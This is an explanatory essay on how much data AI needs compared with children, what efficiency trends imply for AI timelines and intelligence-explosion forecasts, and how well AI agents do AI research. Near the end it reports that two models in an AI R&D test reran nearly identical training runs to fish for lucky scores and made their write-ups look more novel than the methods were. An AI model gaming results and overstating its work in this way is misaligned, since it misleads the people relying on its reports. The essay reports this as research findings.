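Children also see, hear and touch things, which a word count doesn't include. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. At the same rate, a 12-year-old would have taken in about 170 times as much.

The LessWrong post corrects several of these figures. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% rather than doubling the total. With a million fibres per eye and 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the visual input is

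1 million × 10 × 1.2 × 200 million = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this estimate, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as a leading model gets from text.

Gwern objects that the raw amount of data means little because most of it is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. At 250 tokens a picture and one picture a second, 12 years of waking life comes to 50 billion tokens. That fits Patel's estimate that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. But at 4 bits a token, the LessWrong figure equals 600 trillion tokens, 12,000 times as many. Depending on how much of vision one treats as redundant, a child receives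 anywhere from hundreds of times less data than a leading model to 15 times as much.

Evidence from blind and deaf people is more useful than either calculation. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, yet people who are blind from birth or both deaf and blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. If intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data, losing nearly all of it should severely impair it. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

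This is good evidence that people don't need vision to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence that they don't need sensory experience in general, because a blind child still learns about objects by touching them and moving among them, and may learn much of what sight would have taught through other senses. Gwern also reports that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tasks while their reasoning ability remains normal, so missing input seems to matter for some skills. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison that counts what children see should also count the images and video that leading models train on.

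Children may also have an advantage because they choose much of what they experience. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a position paper from 2026, proposes systems that switch between learning by observation and learning by action, as people and animals do. In theory, a learner can need far fewer examples if it picks the most informative ones. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children don't choose very well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game they often seem to act at random.

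### Learning one more skill

An adult who learns a new job starts with decades of experience, so the closest equivalent in AI is a trained model learning something new. The LessWrong post argues that models look much better in this comparison. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar software library after reading its documentation. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, which supports this argument.

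Gwern lists other comparisons in which neural networks seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. One experiment compared the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a transformer. Another comparison is between the number of games AlphaZero played against itself and the number professionals have played in all of history. That is a fairer standard for AlphaZero than one player's career, because a modern professional learns from centuries of other people's games. Gwern is puzzled that networks do so well in narrow comparisons when their pretraining takes so much data.

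*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) directly compared people and models that learned the same alchemy game and chose their own goals while practising. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during practice, but their scores fell significantly in the test that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on problems like those it had practised and close to the human level on unfamiliar ones. Newer models may do better, but these results show that fast progress in practice isn't enough evidence that a model has learned what a person would.

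Patel disputes that pretraining accounts for the gap, because trained models still need a lot of data for each new skill. By Patel's account, AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. There are even job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student works through a textbook problem once or twice.

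These examples don't measure how much data a model needs. A company may pay for 1,000 examples to raise the success rate from 90% to 99% for millions of customers, even if the model had learned the task after ten. Repeated attempts at one problem also share the same question and correct answer, so 1,000 attempts are closer to extra passes over the data than to 1,000 new problems. They mainly use more compute.

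Still, Patel is right that a model that learns a programming language from documentation in its prompt has to read it again in the next conversation, while a person retains the language and improves with use. Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment, which would compare how many examples a trained model and a human trainee each need to learn a professional skill permanently.

### How much a bigger brain could save

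Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain might need less data simply because it is larger. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with a guess of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. But he uses Hoffmann's scaling law to argue that even an infinitely large model would need only about 10 times less data.

The derivation is short. In the scaling law, the loss above the floor E is the sum of a size term, A/N^a, and a data term, B/D^b. For a compute-optimal model, a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b, so the size term is b/a times the data term, and the loss above the floor is

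(1 + b/a)·B/D^b

If N grows without limit, the size term disappears. The infinitely large model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a)·B/D^b

Solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving is about 8.5-fold with Hoffmann's original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and about 7-fold with the refitted ones. The formula contains neither N nor D, so the limit is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. A model with 20 times as many parameters, which is Patel's estimate of the brain's advantage, would need 4 to 4.5 times less data, only about half of this saving.

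However, developers often train small models far past the compute-optimal ratio. Size limits such a model more than data does, so enlarging it would save much more data than enlarging a compute-optimal model would. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the refitted law, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 170 times less text, or about 55 times less using the original constants. Even with the larger saving, the model would need about 90 billion tokens, or 450 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

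The formula may also be badly wrong for anything like a brain. A compute-optimal model has one parameter per 20 tokens, while a person who has 100 trillion synapses and has encountered 200 million words has 500,000 synapses per word, a ratio 10 million times higher. q0 probably went unusually far in this direction for a language model experiment, with 18 parameters per token.

The law assumes that a model is trained on each text only once. A very large model trained on each text many times, with the strong weight decay and ensembles that Kim and colleagues used, might therefore do better than the law predicts.

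The saving could also be smaller if the larger of the two terms mostly determines the loss, as in Huang's version of the law. Removing the size term from a compute-optimal model would then barely reduce the loss, because the data term is about as large.

Even the 20-fold difference in size is uncertain, because synapses and parameters are very different. In one study, it took an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron, which suggests that synapse counts understate the brain's capacity. Byrnes replies that much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to its function. Similarly, a detailed physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, although all that matters in a computer is whether the transistor is on or off.

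Gwern proposes that brains gain more from their size than current networks do because they learn by making very large adjustments to a very large network. Such a network would perform badly for a long time, memorise little and eventually settle on a solution that generalises well. This would explain several odd facts about human learning, but Gwern labels the idea unlikely, and no one has tested it at the proposed scale of trillions of parameters.

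Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models. That seems right for language models trained in the usual way, since 8.5-fold and 170-fold are both far below 50,000-fold. But the conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem, because the scaling law predicts loss, and people are not especially good at predicting the next token. The brain may acquire the abilities people care about without reaching the loss a language model needs to acquire them.

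### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, run every year since 2023, avoids some of these difficulties by giving models roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The organisers supply a 100-million-word dataset that includes 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles.

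Since 2025, the BabyLM Challenge rules have also limited entrants to about ten passes over the data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that children don't hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes had favoured teams with more computers. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit the number of operations, so entrants can still use a larger model or process each word more than once per pass.

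The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model was GPT-BERT, which learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in hidden words. It scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual adults score nearly 90%, and a majority vote among adults scores 96%.

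That is close to human performance, but the comparison makes the model look more data-efficient than it is. Children handle grammar much as adults do by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, most of them only once. GPT-BERT's training text also differed from what children hear. Only about a fifth of it was transcribed speech, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model. The count of 10 or 100 million words excludes the text used to train that other model.

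Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn. To turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words did barely better than guessing on tests of this kind, and more words within that range didn't help. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from training on speech instead of written text. The kind of input would probably matter if the models learned language as children do.

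Better methods have helped a lot on BLiMP, the easier test. ELC-BERT, a 2023 entry, scored 80% after training on 10 million words, while an ordinary GPT-2 model scored 75% after training on 100 million. That is more than a 10-fold gain in data efficiency on this test. Part of the gain may be because 2023 entries could make any number of passes over their training data, and because ELC-BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, which helps in judging complete sentences but is less useful for producing them.

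Progress has since slowed. The latest published results appear to be the findings from November 2025. Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which served as a baseline. GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and the best baseline 57.3. The most popular approach was to present text in order of difficulty, but new training objectives and model designs worked better.

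Some of the 2025 models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, even though Llama was trained on trillions of tokens. So the extra text hardly helps with basic grammar, but it matters far more for knowledge and reasoning. The small models fell well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes answering questions about a passage. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving irrelevant answers.

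These small models also can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. The organisers had hoped to use prompts in place of some of the extra training that the tests require, but found that the models had seen too little text for this to work. They cite research showing that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. This weakens the argument that in-context learning is the fair comparison with human learning, because people learn new tasks from a few examples after far less text than current models need to acquire that ability.

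Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap so far. In 2024, no entry in the track for images and text beat the baselines, and in 2025 the track's only entry scored below them. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied was partly to blame, so these results are poor evidence about the value of vision. For 2026, BabyLM merged that track into the main ones. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The 2026 tests also compare the order in which models and children learn words, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

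### Tests alongside real children

Some researchers compare models with children directly, though usually without matching their training data. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tests models that process images and text on the same six kinds of task that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question right. But all the models scored close to chance at recognising rotated shapes, and even the best did poorly on puzzles that require finding a pattern in a grid of pictures.

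Newer models may do better, but these mixed results show that a single ratio of words to tokens doesn't fully describe the data gap. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. A model can also receive vastly more text than a child and still lack a spatial skill that most children pick up without lessons.

A vision model can now learn from about as much experience as a child has. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a random tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and it must learn how things move to predict the rest of the later frame well.

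The researchers then probe the network by changing its input slightly. To find the edges of an object, for example, they shift a small patch of the picture and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it. This requires no labelled examples.

The network identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o. It separated objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of human-labelled images, though slightly worse than the best. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did similarly on most tasks, even when it was trained in a single pass through the recordings in chronological order, with clips shuffled only within short periods. V-JEPA2, an existing video model, did much worse on a test of simple physics when trained on the children's video instead of its usual data, so the method made a large difference.

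This is the best evidence so far that the right design can bring the data requirement down to a child's level, but it covers a narrow set of abilities. The network doesn't learn the names of things, and the tests don't cover object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Aw and colleagues also had too little data on children to compare the network with them on each task, so they compared it with other AI systems instead.

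The result also depends on procedures that Aw and colleagues wrote to extract depth or objects from the network's predictions. They suggest that evolution may have given children similar circuits. Such procedures are short enough to fit in a genome, which supports the view that evolution reduced the data children need through the brain's design rather than through stored knowledge. But the researchers knew in advance that they wanted depth, motion and objects, and nobody has a comparable list for everything a child learns from language.

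## What different rates of efficiency growth imply for timelines

Forecasters turn an efficiency trend into a date by comparing the computation developers will be able to use in each future year with the computation that some level of capability requires. They measure the available amount in effective compute, which depends on spending and chip prices as well as on methods:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency multiplier

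The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement.

### Biological anchors

The requirement is harder to estimate than the growth, because nobody has built the system in question. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* used the human brain as a guide. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's main estimates multiply three quantities:

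training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

The FLOP per second depends on the size of the model, which Cotra based on estimates of how much computation the brain performs. The number of samples grows with the number of parameters. The length of a sample is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to the model's parameters helped. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every word, but one learning to run a company might not get any for months.

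Training compute grows in proportion to the length of each sample. For example, a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^13 samples would take 10^29 FLOP to train if each sample lasts a second, about 10^34 if each lasts a day, and about 3 × 10^36 if each lasts a year. The compute per second and the number of samples are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Data efficiency affects the compute requirement through the number of samples. A method that needed a tenth as many samples would cut the required compute tenfold, as long as the model stayed the same size and used each sample once. The best methods from the NanoGPT Slowrun make so many passes over the text that they would raise the compute requirement.

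Cotra also considered a much lower anchor, the computation a brain performs in the first few decades of life. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor little weight. It would be right only if developers had a learning method as data-efficient as the brain's.

The median date for transformative AI in Cotra's report was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Cotra chose a low rate partly because progress on benchmarks might overstate progress on useful work. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this low rate may have made the forecast more than a decade too late. Ho thinks Cotra's latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

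### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecast based on a scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need to write a scientific paper that an expert couldn't tell from one written by a human.

The excess loss, L − E, links loss to this test by measuring how far the model's predictions are from the real patterns in human text. A perfect judge who reads a passage and updates the odds that a machine wrote it would reach odds of roughly e^(k·(L−E)) after k tokens. The judge would reach odds of 10 to 1 after about 23 tokens if the excess loss were 0.1, and after about 2,300 tokens if it were 0.001.

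Epoch AI's central assumptions are that the text must pass for human over about 21,000 tokens and that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge to tell the difference. A perfect judge would then need about 400 tokens, which corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.006. Under Hoffmann's original scaling law, reaching that loss takes roughly 10^34 FLOP with 2023 methods.

That requirement is very uncertain. Using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted would lower it more than 100-fold. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. It therefore moves the estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP by a fixed proportion, a judgement that cuts the requirement several hundred-fold, from 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31.

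Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times Cotra's lifetime anchor. Epoch AI then assumes that efficiency grows at a rate based on the 2.5-fold yearly gain in computer vision, adjusted for differences between fields, and that the total gain from better methods has a limit, with a median of about 160,000-fold.

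Under these assumptions, transformative AI has a 57% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. The median arrival year is 2029, and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view.

The forecast accounts for compute but not for whether there is enough data. With Hoffmann's original constants, a compute-optimal model would need about 2 × 10^18 tokens to reach an excess loss of 0.006, thousands of times the estimated stock of public text. The refitted constants reduce that to about 40 times the stock. Better compute efficiency would help only if it also reduced the need for text, or if developers could generate text that was just as useful.

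### Automation as a gradual curve

More recent models don't assume that everything changes at one threshold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research. METR is a research group that tests what AI systems can do. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model on which it is based. The fraction f of research tasks that AI can do is

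f = 1/(1 + (H/(C·S))^v)

C is compute, S is the efficiency multiplier, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v determines how quickly extra effective compute leads to more automation. Efficiency itself grows at the rate

S′/S = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ / S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers. They work only on tasks that AI can't do, so as f rises, each remaining task gets more people. More compute allows more experiments. Dividing by S^β reflects the assumption that improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

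METR assumes that efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. METR describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", and the exercise took about 15 hours.

People who agree on how fast efficiency is growing could still disagree by years about when it would lead to a given level of automation, because they may assume different values of v. The formula for f implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 99^(1/v)-fold rise in effective compute. METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the rise could be from about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, before allowing for faster research or slower growth in compute.

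### A 1,000-fold rise in effective compute

If training compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency grows s-fold, the number of years a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute takes is

log 1,000 / (log c + log s)

The table uses three rates of efficiency growth from earlier sections: 1.57-fold from the experiment that paired old and new recipes with old and new texts, about 3-fold from the records of pretrained models, and Ho's best guess of 10-fold.

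| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency grows 1.57-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 8.1 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| None | 15.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the disagreement about efficiency changes the date by only about two years. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, it changes the date by five and a half years, and if compute stops growing, by twelve. The rate of efficiency growth therefore matters most to forecasters who expect money, chips or electricity to run short.

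Errors in the estimated requirement also matter more when growth is slow. If the true requirement is ten times higher than a forecaster thinks, the date is 11 months later when compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, but 2.7 years later when compute grows 1.5-fold and efficiency 1.57-fold.

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

The columns of the table measure different things, so they are not low, middle and high estimates of one quantity. The 1.57-fold rate comes from small models and leaves out post-training. The 3-fold rate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, a period when compute was rising. Ho's 10-fold rate is a judgement about recent progress in all of training.

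A forecaster has to use a rate of efficiency growth that measures progress toward the chosen requirement. The Direct Approach defines its requirement by loss, and reasoning at length can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its loss toward the target. A 10-fold rate that counts gains from reasoning would therefore give a date that is too early. If the rate includes gains from post-training, the compute figure must also include post-training.

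Gains from distillation mostly help developers match existing models, so multiplying a compute budget by them would overstate what the next large training run could achieve.

The rows and columns aren't independent either. Some improvements save more compute at larger scale, so part of the measured efficiency growth happened because compute was growing. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought estimated that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 (3.5-fold a year) with compute growing as it did, but would have risen only about 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

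If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency growth stays at 3.5-fold, a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute takes 4.2 years. If efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year, it takes 6.7 years. The true figure should be between these, since compute would still be growing a little. Even 1.9-fold may be too high a rate for the future, because nearly all of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

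### When AI does the research

These calculations treat efficiency growth as a fixed trend, but AI could speed it up. If AI systems took over the search for more efficient methods, their discoveries would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would find further improvements. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it accelerates without new hardware.

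Whether efficiency growth accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest version of the argument, doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research that AI does each day, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, while at exactly 1 every doubling takes the same time. For example, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last when r is 2, and twice as long when r is 0.5.

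To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort:

r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in total research effort)

If total effort had tripled every year, for example, the efficiency rates of 1.57, 3 and 10 would imply values of 0.41, 1 and 2.1. The rate therefore determines how fast effective compute grows now and also affects whether growth would accelerate once AI did the research.

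Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Ho, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that these estimates assume efficiency grew 3-fold a year. Ho thinks a rate closer to 10-fold should raise r several-fold. The formula above gives an increase of about 2.1-fold, which would still put many estimates well above 1. But the efficiency and effort figures have to cover the same years. If the 10-fold rate applies only to recent years, when companies were also hiring quickly and spending far more on experiments, r would rise by less.

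### Whether compute holds research back

Scale-dependent improvements weaken the case for an explosion. The formula for r treats the whole gain in efficiency as a result of research, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 just because developers trained larger models. On Forethought's figures, counting only the gain at fixed compute would roughly halve r. AI researchers without additional training compute couldn't rely on the gains that come from training larger models.

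Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Different improvements may be worth having at each new level of compute, so if an explosion began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP, there might be many useful methods to find that don't help at 10^27. Larger experiments also make good scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise. This is possible, but an argument that the past is a poor guide is weaker than evidence that future progress will be faster.

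Progress from data may depend less on compute. Ho suggests that AI researchers might cause an explosion just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. After weighing these arguments, Ho now considers an explosion less likely and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at about 15%.

Davidson is more confident. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) gives a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. If ordinary progress is 12-fold a year (4 × 3), Ho's 100,000-fold gain equals between four and five years of progress, so Davidson and Ho disagree substantially.

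Experiments also need compute, and METR's model gives human and AI labour an exponent α of only about 0.1 to 0.35. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, labour would only quadruple. With the same compute, METR's exponents imply that research output would rise by 15% to 64%. Adding millions of AI researchers may also bring smaller gains than their number suggests, because someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argued that models of an intelligence explosion leave out this limit.

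### AI agents looking for efficiency gains

A study METR published in April 2026 provides some direct evidence of how well AI does this research. It covers all 77 records that 36 contributors had set in the NanoGPT speedrun since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR graded how original each idea was, with help from an AI coding tool.

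Ideas rated shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting the batch size in stages, contributed a gain of about 21-fold, and deeper ideas only about 1.5-fold. Methods taken directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adapted methods 3.0-fold, and methods invented during the speedrun 1.6-fold. Some of these inventions may be worth more elsewhere, though. Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that came out of the speedrun, is now used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

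Four of the records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. None of the four used a deep idea, but they looked much like recent records set by people alone. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a problem human contestants had missed for months. These four successes don't support strong conclusions, because nobody disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computation the agents used or how closely people directed them.

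Newer models have gone further on this kind of task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved most of their speedup by shortening the training schedule. Unlike them, Claude Fable improved on a stronger program that an earlier AI system had produced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

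In a speedrun, an agent starts with a working program and a clear number to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's harder test, in which models had to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the method.

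On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods look newer and more useful than they were. In its private reasoning, Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

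Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seemed to recall the paper from their training but still fell short of its result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. However, this is a single task, and a model that fails to match one successful paper might still do better than most human attempts, which rarely lead to a method worth publishing.

### Choosing experiments more efficiently

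*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of the work, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Every participant uses the same agent, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for scientific skill.

The eight secret tasks cover areas such as choosing pretraining text and training small language models. In a published example, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them reaches the lowest loss. Each participant gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

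They then calculated each model's efficiency multiplier relative to the expert, measured in hours of computing. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because late in an experiment, when improvements come slowly, a slightly better score can take many more hours of computing to reach. A forecaster who needs to know how much a fixed research budget will achieve should use the multiplier, but it makes progress look more dramatic than the scores do.

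Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for originality and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. This lack of originality may not slow research much at first, since people got most of their 31-fold gain in the speedrun from similarly modest ideas. It matters more for a long acceleration, which may depend on new designs as important as the transformer.

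Progress on the tasks is also easier to measure than progress in most real research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so their scores might have fallen too.

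Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, using parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at small, easily scored experiments improves at the same rate as skill at frontier research, including choosing which problems to work on.

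They also tested Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 economic model of AI research. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, efficiency growth would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, growth would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

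## Whether low data efficiency has held AI back

Since 2024, AI models have improved faster than before on most of the measures that researchers track, even though leading models still train on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. AI therefore does not seem to need to learn from as little data as people do before it can become much more capable.

### A faster trend since the first reasoning models

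For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

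They fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results, added the next model to the data and repeated this. This is a better test than fitting the whole record at once, because a flexible curve can match past results closely and still predict badly.

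Two straight lines, one for models that reason at length and one for models that don't, predicted better than a single steady trend on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

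The faster trend came with heavier use of reinforcement learning. This method requires many repeated attempts, which are practical in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Data efficiency is therefore a poor guide to progress where developers can generate as many practice attempts as they want. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

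### Tasks that take a person a week

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates equal growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a 10-fold increase a year.

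The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. METR treated the time people take on each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

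Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, so the small difference in difficulty across it can't explain their recent gains.

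A more serious objection is that the tasks resemble what companies train on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks. A company could buy training data for those skills, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. METR's longer tasks should make the measure less sensitive to a few successes, but they don't remove the effect of targeted training. If the objection is right, the trend still shows that models can become very capable without learning efficiently, but only at the kinds of work companies have paid to train them on.

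### Where the answers are harder to check

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

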